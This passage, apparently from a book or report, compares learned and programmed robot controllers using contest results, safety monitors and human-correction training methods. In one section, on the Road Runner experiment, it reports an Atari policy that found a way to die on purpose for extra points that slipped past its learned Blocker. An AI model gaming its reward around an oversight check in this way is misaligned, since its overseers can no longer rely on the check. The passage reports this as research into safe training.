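The US Army Research Laboratory built both programmed and learned methods into one robot, RoMan, before the contest began. RoMan had arms for moving objects, and its jobs included clearing debris so that soldiers wouldn't have to. Before it could drag a branch out of the way, its software had to recognise the branch and work out its orientation.

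By 2021, the laboratory had paired two methods of recognising objects. One was deep learning, in which engineers train a many-layered network on large numbers of examples. The other compared sensor readings with a library of stored object models and chose the model and position that fitted best. Engineers need only one model to add an object to the library, but this method can't identify anything missing from it. A trained network may recognise a branch of a shape it has never encountered, but the laboratory had reason to doubt that it could get enough examples. C4ISRNET's *the dirty secret behind autonomous machines* (2018) quotes Alexander Kott, then the laboratory's chief scientist, as saying that machine learning's successes depended on enormous amounts of clean data, such as a million pictures of cats and a million of dogs, and that this was "not going to happen on the battlefield".

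The U.S. Army's *Army researchers test human-like robots* describes an exercise in which RoMan cleared several pieces of debris, dragged a heavy object and opened a container to remove a bag. RoMan combines programmed and learned control, and these results are for the whole robot, so they don't show how often either method succeeded or which did better. The U.S. Army's later *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* reports a programme manager's claim that the laboratory's vehicles can now drive through dense vegetation "at operational speeds", but this claim doesn't separate the two methods either.

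### Five years of the same obstacle contest

BARN gives much better evidence. Each contest starts in simulation, where the organisers run every entry ten times through each of 50 courses that the teams haven't seen. A run scores zero if the robot hits something or doesn't reach the goal. In 2022, a successful run scored between 0.125 and 0.25, depending on speed:

score = optimal time / actual time, with the actual time counted as at least 4 and at most 8 times the optimal time

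Temple's learned controller, DRL-VO, came first with an average score of 0.2415. No run could score more than 0.25, so at least 96.6% of its runs must have succeeded. The University of Texas at Austin came behind it with a programmed system that averaged 0.2310, which means at least 92.4% of that system's runs succeeded.

The best three teams then went to Philadelphia, where the organisers had built three real courses out of about 200 cardboard boxes. None of the three systems, as submitted, could finish a trial without a collision. The organisers changed the rules to give each team 30 minutes per course to adjust its system. Each team then ran five timed trials on each course, and the best three counted. Texas succeeded in 8 of 9 trials, the University of Virginia in 4 and Temple in 2. Temple's learned policy fell from first place with at least 96.6% to last place with 22%.

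This was a rather unfair comparison for the learned method. Temple had trained its policy on a smaller robot, the Turtlebot2, and most of its collisions were light grazes along the side that a smaller robot might have avoided. The team had also designed the policy for crowds, and because the contest had no pedestrians, they filled its pedestrian map with zeros. But the result is still some evidence about how easily each kind of controller can be repaired. The Texas team spent about 20 minutes of each half-hour session changing settings until the robot could get through the course, then ran three cautious trials before trying to go faster. Temple had the same amount of time but could adjust only the programmed parts around its policy.

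The later contests went like this:

| Finals | Best learned entry | Best programmed entry | Main difficulty in comparing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Philadelphia | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 | Team trained the policy on a smaller robot |
| 2023, London | Second place | First place | Teams adjusted their systems on site |
| 2024, Yokohama | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | The controller that LiCS copied was absent |
| 2025, Atlanta | Did not run | 7 of 9 | The learned entry's team member fell ill |
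| 2026, Vienna | None in the finals | 7 of 9 | No learned rival, and radio interference |

The 2023 contest was larger, with ten teams in simulation and six invited to the finals, according to the organisers' 2023 report. A programmed system won and finished all three courses. The runner-up built on a learned controller that the organisers supplied as a baseline.

LiCS won in 2024, the only win on the real courses by a controller trained to turn sensor readings directly into speeds. It completed all ten trials on the first two courses, in about half the time its nearest rival took, and failed all five on the third and hardest. Each of the two programmed runners-up succeeded in 5 of 15 trials, compared with 10 for LiCS. The official score was closer, at 6 to 5, because it counted only the best three trials on each course. One runner-up probably had a sensor bug on the second course but completed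 the third course three times, so neither kind of controller was better on every course.

LiCS was a hybrid, though. A programmed search chose its route, and for the real courses the team added a programmed layer that checked each command for collisions. LiCS beat the controller it had copied, but the two competed only in simulation because that controller's team didn't enter the finals.

In 2025, the KAIST team switched to reinforcement learning, hoping that the new controller would carry over better from simulation to real courses. It scored slightly lower in simulation than its predecessor (0.4611 instead of 0.4762, out of a new maximum of 0.5), and it wasn't tested on the real courses because the team member in Atlanta was ill. All four finalists that year used programmed controllers, as did all four in 2026. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) think programmed controllers suit very tight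 courses because they are robust, explainable, easy to debug and, above all, easy to adjust. They think learning may be more useful for camera images, off-road driving and moving among people. The two finals show that successful teams prefer to build programmed controllers, but not that learned ones would have lost.

Programmed controllers also depended heavily on the people adjusting them. Since 2025, the organisers have tested systems on real courses before letting the teams change any settings. In 2026, only one of twelve of these "cold trials" succeeded. The winning team, IN2BOT from the Beijing Institute of Technology, had scored 0.4975 out of 0.5 in simulation, which means that at least 99.5% of its runs succeeded, but it failed all three of its cold trials. A programmed controller whose settings suit one kind of course has a problem much like distribution shift, which is usually associated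 with learned behaviour, but an engineer can correct it in minutes.

The scoring also makes the robots look more reliable than they were. Because only the best three of five trials count on each course, a robot that succeeds in half its trials will score about 6.8 out of 9 on average. IN2BOT scored 7 out of 9 with 7 successes in 18 attempts, including the cold trials. The runner-up, EW-Glab, also had 7 successes in 18, but five came on one course, where only three counted. It also spent most of its session on the third course unable to connect to the robot because a nearby robot race disrupted the wireless link. The 2026 contest therefore gives little reason to prefer the winner's design to the runner-up's, and even less to draw conclusions about programmed controllers in general.

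A team's rank in simulation is also a poor guide to how it will do on the real courses. The simulation winner went on to win the finals in 2024 and 2026, but in 2022 the simulation winner came last among the finalists, and the team that won the 2025 finals had come seventh in simulation.

### Drone racing

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song et al., 2023) found that a drone policy trained by reinforcement learning did better than optimal control, a programmed method, at flying through a series of gates as fast as possible.

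Optimal control first uses equations for the drone's motion to plan a fast path through the gates, then picks motor commands that keep the drone close to that path. The learned policy doesn't follow a planned path. The researchers trained it in simulation, rewarding it for progress through the gates and varying the drone's properties so that it also learned to cope when the drone didn't respond quite as expected.

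The learned policy outperformed optimal control, which the researchers attributed to the methods' different objectives. The programmed controller is designed to follow a planned path, which is only a substitute for racing well. If the air pushes the drone half a metre to the left, the controller uses thrust to return to the path, even if that path is no longer the fastest way to the next gate. The policy can instead head for the gate from the drone's current position.

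This was a fairer comparison than the first BARN contest, because one research group built both controllers for the same task. The result still depended on how well that group implemented optimal control. Racing also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because the goal is easy to turn into a reward, the engineers can simulate the track in advance, and a crash in training does no damage. Three human pilots also raced against the drone, but those races tested the drone's speed and don't help to compare the two methods.

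In the drone and BARN tests, learned controllers did better the closer their training was to the test. The learned drone policy flew the task its engineers had trained it for. LiCS was trained on simulated box fields with the Jackal, and did well until the real courses became extremely tight. DRL-VO was trained on another robot in a crowded lobby, and did badly. Programmed systems did best when the course was new and a skilled person had time to adjust them.

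### Robot arms under changed conditions

Researchers have measured this dependence on training conditions more closely with robot arms. Many arms now use vision-language-action models, which are large learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into arm movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a simulated test that changes one aspect of a familiar task at a time. For example, it alters the lamp's colour, the direction of the light and the shadows. It also moves the camera up to twice as far away, swings it around the scene or turns it by 2 to 10 degrees.

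*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results for a policy called w²VLA:

| Change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Reworded instruction | 88.6% |
| Sensor noise | 88.1% |
| Different background | 87.5% |
| Different lighting | 87.0% |
| Different object layout | 67.3% |
| Different camera position | 9.8% |

The policy's success rate averages 71% over the six kinds of change, but its rate under most of them is far from that average. A factory that keeps its camera and parts in fixed places could expect nearly 89% of tasks to succeed. If someone knocks the camera out of position, the factory could expect far fewer to succeed.

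Other models have different weak points. The well-known π0 and OpenVLA-OFT lost 14.8 and 20.4 percentage points under sensor noise, while w²VLA lost half a point. So a buyer can't assume that a learned policy that copes with dim light will also cope with a grainy image, or that two policies with similar overall scores will fail under the same conditions. The test's designers chose how far to move the camera and how much to alter the light, so the results don't prove that camera changes are generally worse than lighting changes.

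More data had not solved the problem as of late 2025. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) notes that performance drops sharply under new camera angles, lighting or noise, even in models trained on millions of demonstrations. It argues that these changes mostly disrupt the model's internal picture of where things are. If so, engineers may be able to repair that part without retraining the whole model, and the paper reports strong results on new camera angles from doing this.

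None of these tests included a programmed controller, so they don't show which kind is better. A programmed arm might do just as badly at first. If someone turns its camera by 10 degrees without telling the software, the arm will reach about 18 centimetres to one side of an object a metre from the camera. But the repair is again different, because an engineer can measure the camera's new position and enter it. The tests were also simulated and mostly changed one thing at a time, whereas moving a real robot to another room changes the lamp, table, background and camera together. *Colosseum V2* (2026), another test for robot arms, has 19 changes, including the size and texture of objects, and a condition that applies them all at once.

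### Learning the settings of a programmed planner

If programmed systems work well but need constant adjustment, engineers can leave the planner alone and train software to adjust it. *APPL* (2021), short for adaptive planner parameter learning, sets this out as

a = G(x; θ)

where x is the robot's situation (its position, sensor readings and goal), θ is the list of settings (inflation radius, sampling rate and so on), and a is the resulting forward and turning speed. G is the programmed planner. Ordinary learning replaces G with a network that may have millions of parameters. APPL keeps G as it is and learns only which θ to use where, so the robot might drive with one group of settings in an open hall and another in a narrow corridor.

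There are several ways to learn θ. In *APPLD* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a person who needn't know anything about planners drives the robot by remote control, and the software looks for settings that make the planner drive similarly. On two robots, the planner with these learned settings could outperform the same planner with settings chosen by experts, and even the person who gave the demonstration. But Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) point out in *APPLR* that settings learned from one demonstration suit only the place where it happened. They used reinforcement learning in many simulated places instead, and their method did better than both hand-chosen settings and those learned from demonstrations. Other versions learn from a person's ratings or corrections, and *APPLV* (2026) uses a vision-language-action model to choose the settings.

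In the 2022 BARN simulation, the organisers ran one planner, the dynamic window approach, with fixed and learned settings on the same 50 courses, which isolates the effect of the settings. The planner scored 0.1627 with its default settings, 0.1709 with a higher speed limit and 0.1979 with learned settings from APPLR, 16% above the better fixed version. A controller learned end to end scored 0.2042. E-Band, another programmed planner, scored 0.2053 with fixed settings, so switching to E-Band improved the score more than learning settings for the dynamic window approach.

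*APPLE* (2021), which describes the version that uses ratings, argues for keeping the planner mainly because people can verify its safety and explain its behaviour, and because it performs more consistently in new places. Learning the settings preserves some of these advantages, since the planner still discards every curve that hits an obstacle on its map, whatever θ the learned part picks. But if θ includes the inflation radius, the learned part can shrink the safety margin to nothing, and the robot may clip a box that the map shows a centimetre away from its path. Engineers who want to keep the safety guarantee have to set a lower limit on the radius that learning can't change.

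### A programmed monitor around a learned controller

In runtime assurance, the learned controller drives until a programmed monitor takes control away from it. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) divides into a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers on equipment where a mistake would be dangerous.

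*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the switching rule in words: the monitor transfers control to the safe controller when letting the learned one continue would violate the safety conditions. For a robot that can safely stand still, the safe controller is just a brake, and the rule becomes a single line. Suppose the robot moves at speed v, its brakes slow it at a rate a, and t is the delay between a sensor reading and the moment the brakes act. The robot covers a distance vt before it starts to slow down and v²/2a while braking. The monitor has to switch as soon as the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead is no greater than

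v²/2a + vt

At 2 m/s, with braking at 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.25 seconds, that is

2²/(2 × 2) + 2 × 0.25 = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 metres.

At 1 m/s, it is only half a metre. The monitor needs just the robot's speed and the distance to the obstacle, not an explanation of how the learned controller works or why it set a particular speed. Engineers can therefore check the monitor even when they can't check the network.

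The BARN teams used rougher versions of this rule. IN2BOT's software monitors a zone in front of the robot that changes with its speed. If an obstacle enters the zone, the robot stops moving forward and turns toward the side with more room. The safety layer around LiCS also handles turns, by checking the curved strip of floor the robot's body would sweep over. For faster vehicles, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates every position the vehicle could soon reach, and switches if any overlaps an obstacle or a place another vehicle could reach.

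An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its safe controller has to do something else. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and then pulling up.

A monitor limits how much a robot can use its learned controller. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used a monitor with a mobile robot's behaviour-cloned controller, and the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. They point out that the learned controller can act freely only in situations from which engineers have proved that the safe controller can recover. If the robot's brakes can manage 2 m/s² but engineers can prove only 1 m/s², the monitor has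 to switch to the safe controller at 2.5 metres instead of 1.5, so the robot loses a metre of working room. Jäger and colleagues' remedy is to prepare several safe controllers and choose between them according to the situation.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup controller's commands while the vehicle is moving. The backup therefore doesn't have to be proved safe in advance, and can even be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

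In the traditional design, once the backup controller takes over from the learned one, it never hands control back. A delivery robot that switched to its backup because a box came too close would stay on it for the rest of the day. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added rules for returning control to the learned controller and used its unsafe commands to retrain the network during operation. Retraining may make overrides rarer, but like any update, it makes the controller's earlier record weaker evidence of how it will behave.

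The proof behind a monitor holds only if its assumptions are true. Suppose the robot's monitor switches at 1.5 metres, but the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s². The robot covers half a metre before it starts to brake, brakes over the remaining metre and hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s. The monitor applied its rule correctly, but the value it used for the braking deceleration a was too high. The rule also assumes that the obstacle stays still. If a person is walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover almost 1.9 metres in the 1.25 seconds the robot needs to stop on a dry floor, so the monitor would have to switch at about 3.4 metres.

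A monitor also can't respond to something its sensors miss. The Jackal's lidar scans one flat plane, so it may miss a table top above that plane or a hole in the floor below it. It also leaves 90 degrees uncovered, which matters because the robot usually escapes by backing up. One BARN team filled this gap from its stored map of earlier readings. Glass and dark surfaces can delay detection. If the lidar first picks up a glass door at 0.8 metres, a robot travelling at 2 m/s will still be going at nearly 1.7 m/s when it hits the door, even with dry brakes and no delay beyond the usual quarter of a second. Adding a second learned system to recognise glass would make the monitor's guarantee depend on a network that nobody has proved correct.

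Some limits are hard to write down. Engineers can tell the mine robot to stay 1.5 metres from an obstacle, but it is much harder to define "don't disturb a casualty", "don't dislodge rubble that is holding up the roof" or "don't block the way out". A rule that keeps the robot away from anything warm would protect casualties, but it would also stop the robot from bringing them water. Even stopping is harmful if the robot blocks the only exit.

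For the failures it covers, a monitor is a much better supervisor than a person, because it reacts in a fraction of a second and doesn't get bored. With the monitor on, the rescue worker no longer needs to watch for walls, but most of the remaining failures are ones the monitor can't detect, such as a misread passage or a robot pushing with high confidence at the wrong pile of rubble. Testers therefore need to measure the share of these failures she catches while the monitor is on.

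## Robots that learn from their supervisors' corrections

When the rescue worker takes over from the robot, she prevents a failure and produces training data. The software can record what the camera showed and how she moved the joystick, and engineers can use the recording to retrain the policy. If this works, she should have to take over less often.

Corrections show a robot how to recover from errors, which demonstrations rarely do. A person who does a task well seldom gets into trouble, so a policy cloned from recordings of her has few examples to copy once a small error takes the robot off her path, and one error makes another more likely. The KAIST team dealt with this by adding noise while recording.

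### How errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give limits on how much damage this can do. Suppose a task takes T steps, and in the situations the expert encounters, the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε at each step. Over the whole task, the policy should then make no more than this many extra mistakes on average:

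T²ε

The chance of making a first error during the task is at most Tε, and that error can cause mistakes on up to T steps, so the average number of mistakes is at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes, even though the policy copies the expert correctly 99.9% of the time. The true average is usually lower. It is about 5 if every step after the first error also goes wrong. But Ross and colleagues point to tasks where mistakes do grow with the square of T, so a task twice as long has about four times as many.

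The limit is much lower if the policy also copies the expert well in the situations it gets itself into, and the expert could recover from its mistakes:

uTε

Here, u is the largest number of mistakes that a single mistake can add to the task, counting itself, if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a mistake leads to no others, u is 1 and the limit is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

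This comparison slightly favors uTε, because ε has a different meaning in each formula. In T²ε it is the error rate in situations the expert reached, and in uTε it is the error rate in the messier situations the policy reached. If the policy errs ten times as often in those situations, the uTε limit rises from 0.1 to 1.

The value of u matters even more. If the robot gets wedged against a wall and the expert would need 20 steps to free it, the limit is 2 mistakes. If the robot walks into a shaft and the expert can't get it out, u can be as large as T and the limit goes back up to 10, so the theoretical guarantee is weakest for the worst accidents.

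### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' method for getting the lower limit is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The robot performs the task with that policy, and the software records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action she would have taken.
4. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
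5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in a final check.

The collection gradually fills with situations the robot gets into and examples of how the expert would get out of them. In the early rounds, the expert can control the robot for some steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't waste her time on situations a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game, with a person as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

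A program can label any situation instantly, but people find labeling hard. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that drivers rely on feeling the car respond, which they can't do if they only label. If the software instead gives a driver control at random steps, the car seems to lag behind the steering wheel, and she may overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when an aircraft starts to oscillate. In both cases, a half-trained policy drives a real car at least some of the time.

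### Who decides when to intervene

In Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated"), a person watches the policy drive and takes over when she thinks it is getting into danger. She steers back to safety, then presses a button to return control. Only her own driving goes into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues compared three policies in a real car on a two-lane road, with simulated parked cars about every 30 metres. The policy trained by cloning alone hit one simulated car and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, while HG-DAgger's had no collisions and stayed on the road. But the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each. If HG-DAgger's drove about as far, its lack of collisions is still consistent, by the rule of three, with a true rate of one every 330 metres. Kelly and colleagues say there was too little driving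 for firm conclusions.

Software can also use the timing of a supervisor's takeovers to estimate when not to trust the policy. HG-DAgger's policy consists of several networks, and the software measures how much they disagree, which the paper calls doubt. It records the doubt at each takeover and uses the average of the last quarter of these values as a threshold. In simulation, the policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations with doubt above the threshold as when it started in situations with doubt below it.

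HG-DAgger needs someone to watch the robot constantly, and Kelly and colleagues warn that it is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot instead asks for help when a situation is novel or risky. A situation counts as novel if several copies of the policy produce very different actions, and as risky if a separate network estimates that the robot is unlikely to finish the task. The supervisor sets how often the robot should ask for help, such as on 1% of steps, and the software sets the thresholds for novelty and risk to match. Once she takes over, she keeps control until the policy's action would be close to hers and the estimated risk is low.

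In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 57 and a cloned policy in 24. The cloned policy had received extra demonstrations containing about as many human actions as the corrections did, so the corrections helped considerably more than the same amount of ordinary demonstration. The result is also fairly independent evidence for HG-DAgger, because another laboratory ran the test and was promoting a different method. It is less clear that ThriftyDAgger is better than HG-DAgger, because its supervisor performed about 44 actions per successful training run, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger.

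Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots. When people watched all three constantly and decided when to step in, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session. With ThriftyDAgger, people played a card-matching game until a robot requested help, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. With an older method that interrupted people 22 times per session, the robots completed only 3.

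A robot can fail without requesting help. When the researchers removed the novelty test, the arm requested help about once every three successful runs and failed in 8 of 20 attempts with a person on call.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to a few people supervising many robots. The software gives each robot a priority score and assigns any free person to the robot with the highest score. The researchers recommend ranking robots that have fallen or become stuck first, then those in unfamiliar situations, then those likely to fall or get stuck soon. All the robots share one policy, so each correction trains the whole fleet. The researchers tested the approach with 100 simulated robots, and with four real arms that two people helped over the internet. Their scoring achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the methods they compared it with. This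 return is roughly the reward the fleet earns per unit of time people spend helping.

A fleet can have a high return on human effort and still be unsafe. Early in training, supervisors who follow the recommended scoring leave fallen robots where they are, because they teach the policy more by steering the others. This is sensible in a simulation, but it would be dangerous if a fallen robot were blocking a road.

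### Blocking actions before they happen

In all these methods, the robot may make a dangerous mistake before anyone corrects it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent such mistakes even during training. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent normally has to try an action to learn that it is bad.

A person checks each action the policy proposes before it takes effect. If she considers it catastrophic, she blocks it, a safe action replaces it and the policy receives a penalty. The software records all her decisions, and engineers train a second network, the Blocker, to imitate them. The Blocker then permanently replaces the person. It does a similar job to the programmed monitors described earlier without anyone having to write its rule, but engineers can't prove that it works.

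Saunders and colleagues tested human oversight on three Atari games, with two of them blocking catastrophic actions for about four and a half hours per game. They defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, or dying on the first level of Road Runner. Policies trained with oversight caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well, whereas those trained without it caused more than 10,000 in each of the three games.

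Road Runner was harder because the policy could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the policy learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight, probably because the Blocker had not learned to recognise danger in that corner. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels for 20,000 frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The final rate was one death per 10,000 frames, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

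The labour cost also grows quickly. Saunders and colleagues calculate the time a person must spend watching as

time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person had to watch for about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per decision × 166 decisions per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts). The time was short because the untrained policy attempted catastrophes often. Once the policy had learned to avoid them, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 decisions. If the rate had been that low from the start, a person would have needed about 110 days of continuous watching to see 120 attempts. For Montezuma's Revenge, a larger game with ledges the player can fall off, the researchers estimate at least a year.

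They also picked catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment without skill, and slowed the games down to give the person time to react. In Pong, the safe action was always to move the paddle up, whereas a car about to skid may have no safe action left. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a related method in which a network detects unsafe states and transfers control to a policy trained on human demonstrations. This method allows more complicated rescues, but they depend on a second learned policy.

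### Corrections combined with practice

DAgger and its variants train a policy to copy a person, so the policy can't be expected to do much better than that person. Newer systems add reinforcement learning, so that the robot also improves through its own practice. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an influential example, HIL-SERL. A person takes over a real robot arm when it goes wrong, and the software adds her corrections to two collections of data, the original demonstrations and the robot's own experience. The learning algorithm uses both.

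*ReF-HIL* (2026) builds on this work, comparing a new method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five real tasks, including precision assembly and handling objects that bend. Each task begins with 20 successful demonstrations, and a person then corrects the arm with a hand controller. The researchers tested the older methods as outsiders, using public code, but they were not neutral, because they had to adapt that code to their own robot and had a rival method to promote.

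*UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an agent to do most of the supervisor's work. The agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, and it learns at the same time as the policy. This should save labour, but the person who remains as a backstop has to watch for failures that both the agent and the policy have missed, which is close to the job Bainbridge thought people do badly.

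In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence describe a vision-language-action model that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles cardboard boxes. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. They then had the robot practise each task, sometimes with an expert who could take over, and people recorded whether each attempt succeeded.

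A second network, called the value function, learns from these attempts to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. Suppose it estimates 300 steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 230. The robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50, so the actions it took have an advantage of +20. If the second estimate is 290, the advantage is −40. The software labels actions whose advantage is above a chosen threshold as positive and the rest as negative, and trains the policy on both. When the robot is in use, the software prompts the policy for positive actions. This method lets the robot learn from a failed attempt without copying it.

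The company reports these results from two rounds of practice:

| Task | Attempts per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | Over 90% success, 50% more items per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

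Practice also more than doubled hourly output for espresso and for a harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate on both. The experts supervised 720 corrected box attempts, which would have taken about 120 hours if each lasted the full ten minutes allowed for success.

These figures come from the developer and don't show how much the corrections contributed. Two of the three tasks in the table improved without corrections, and the box results combine corrected and uncorrected attempts. Amin and colleagues think that corrections help mainly with large mistakes, and that the robot has to refine speed and other details through practice.

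The company also ran the robot for 13 hours straight making espresso. This is good evidence that it can run for a long time, but not that it rarely fails. At one drink every 200 seconds and 90% success, it would fail about 23 times in 13 hours. That may be acceptable for these tasks, since most failures in box assembly came from running out of time, but a 10% failure rate would be far too high if each failure could injure someone.

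### Dangers that nobody has corrected

A robot gets corrections only for situations that arise while somebody is watching. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 17% chance that it came up at all in the 1,920 attempts at assembling boxes. Even if it did, a single correction might not be enough to teach the policy what to do.

Corrections also become scarcer as the policy improves. In HG-DAgger's final round, the expert provided fewer labels than planned because the policy rarely needed help. However, the earlier comparison of supervisors' logs showed that fewer interventions don't prove a policy is safe.

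Kelly and colleagues note another gap in the data, which contain few examples of risky situations because experts tend to avoid them. Suppose the rescue worker always stops the robot two metres from a ledge. This protects the robot, but if it later gets within half a metre of a ledge without her, its policy will have no example of how to back away.

Engineers can fill some of these gaps by causing failures on purpose. For the collar test, Amin and colleagues laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it wrongly, and after 1,200 attempts the fault was largely gone. Saunders and colleagues suggest using policies that seek out catastrophes, perhaps in simulation, so that a person sees more of them per hour. This works for dangers that somebody has thought of. It is also much easier when the robot is folding a T-shirt than when it is working near a ledge, where it would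 need a safety line or a very good simulation.

### Supervisors who teach bad habits

Amin and colleagues label every correction as positive, whatever the value function estimates. They say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but acknowledge that taking over mid-task is disruptive and that even experts' corrections vary in quality. A poor correction therefore enters the training data as an example to follow. The labelling mistakes in Road Runner, made by people who helped design the experiment, had a similar effect.

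A robot can learn the wrong lesson from a good correction, because the supervisor often has information the robot lacks. Suppose the rescue worker hears over the radio that a gallery is about to flood and turns the robot away from it. The robot's camera shows only a dry gallery, so the policy may learn to avoid dry galleries. Engineers could reduce this problem by having her record why she intervened and leaving corrections out of the training data if they rely on information the robot didn't have.

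*UniIntervene++* describes an approach called RLIF that doesn't need the supervisor's actions to be close to ideal. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a penalty, so the policy learns to avoid whatever led to it. But the supervisor still has to step in at the right time. A nervous supervisor who steps in too early would teach the robot to avoid safe places, and people with different levels of experience may step in at different moments.

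Disagreement between supervisors also causes problems. The mathematics of Fleet-DAgger assumes that all supervisors would act the same way. If one steers left around a pillar and another steers right, a simple policy that averages their commands will steer the robot straight into the pillar. When a fleet shares that policy, every robot has the same fault. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoid robots, lists this spread of unsafe knowledge as a risk of networking. An operator could limit this risk by testing each new policy on a few robots before sending it to the rest.

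### After the supervisor leaves

The ThriftyDAgger experiments measured success both with a supervisor available and without one. In a second task, a surgical robot had to thread a cable around four pegs.

| Task and method | With supervisor | Alone | Share of actions by supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, HG-DAgger | 20 of 20 | 57 of 100 | 14% |
| Ring, ThriftyDAgger | 20 of 20 | 73 of 100 | 20% |
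| Cable, HG-DAgger | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 4% |
| Cable, ThriftyDAgger | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 2% |

The robots never failed under supervision but failed in 20% to 43% of attempts without it. With the cable, the supervisor performed only 2% to 4% of the actions, but those few actions often decided whether the attempt succeeded. Anyone judging by a log of who was in control would have underestimated how much the robot needed her. The number of attempts is small, and the gap between 10 and 12 successes in 15 could easily be chance.

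A policy that continues to learn can also forget what it was taught. Saunders and colleagues tried removing the human supervisor and leaving only a large penalty for catastrophes. In Pong, the policy mostly avoided catastrophes but still attempted one about every 80 games while it was learning. The rate fell to about one in 330 games when they switched learning off, and to zero when they also made the policy always choose its preferred action. They concluded that the policy periodically forgot how bad catastrophes were and had to cause one to relearn it, so they kept the Blocker running permanently. In Pong, the Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when they attached it to other policies, including one trained to seek catastrophes out.

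Switching learning off prevents forgetting, but it stops the robot from adapting when its surroundings change. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that HIL-SERL and several later methods don't explicitly address changes in what the robot's camera sees. The tests of robot arms described earlier showed how badly a learned policy can perform after someone moves the camera. A supervisor who is still present can correct the arm, and her corrections become training data for the new view. If she has left, the arm needs another way to detect that its view has changed, and a safe way to stop.

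## Experiments on people who supervise machines

A correction can protect or teach a robot only if the supervisor notices that the robot needs one. Psychologists were studying how often people notice long before robots could learn from corrections. They usually sit volunteers in front of a simulated aircraft, spacecraft or robot and make it fail. They measure how many failures people detect, how long they take to step in, how often they step in needlessly, and how much they trust the machine. The number detected gives the share of failures caught, which is used in the earlier formula, but only for the failures the experimenters chose.

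### Watching while doing something else

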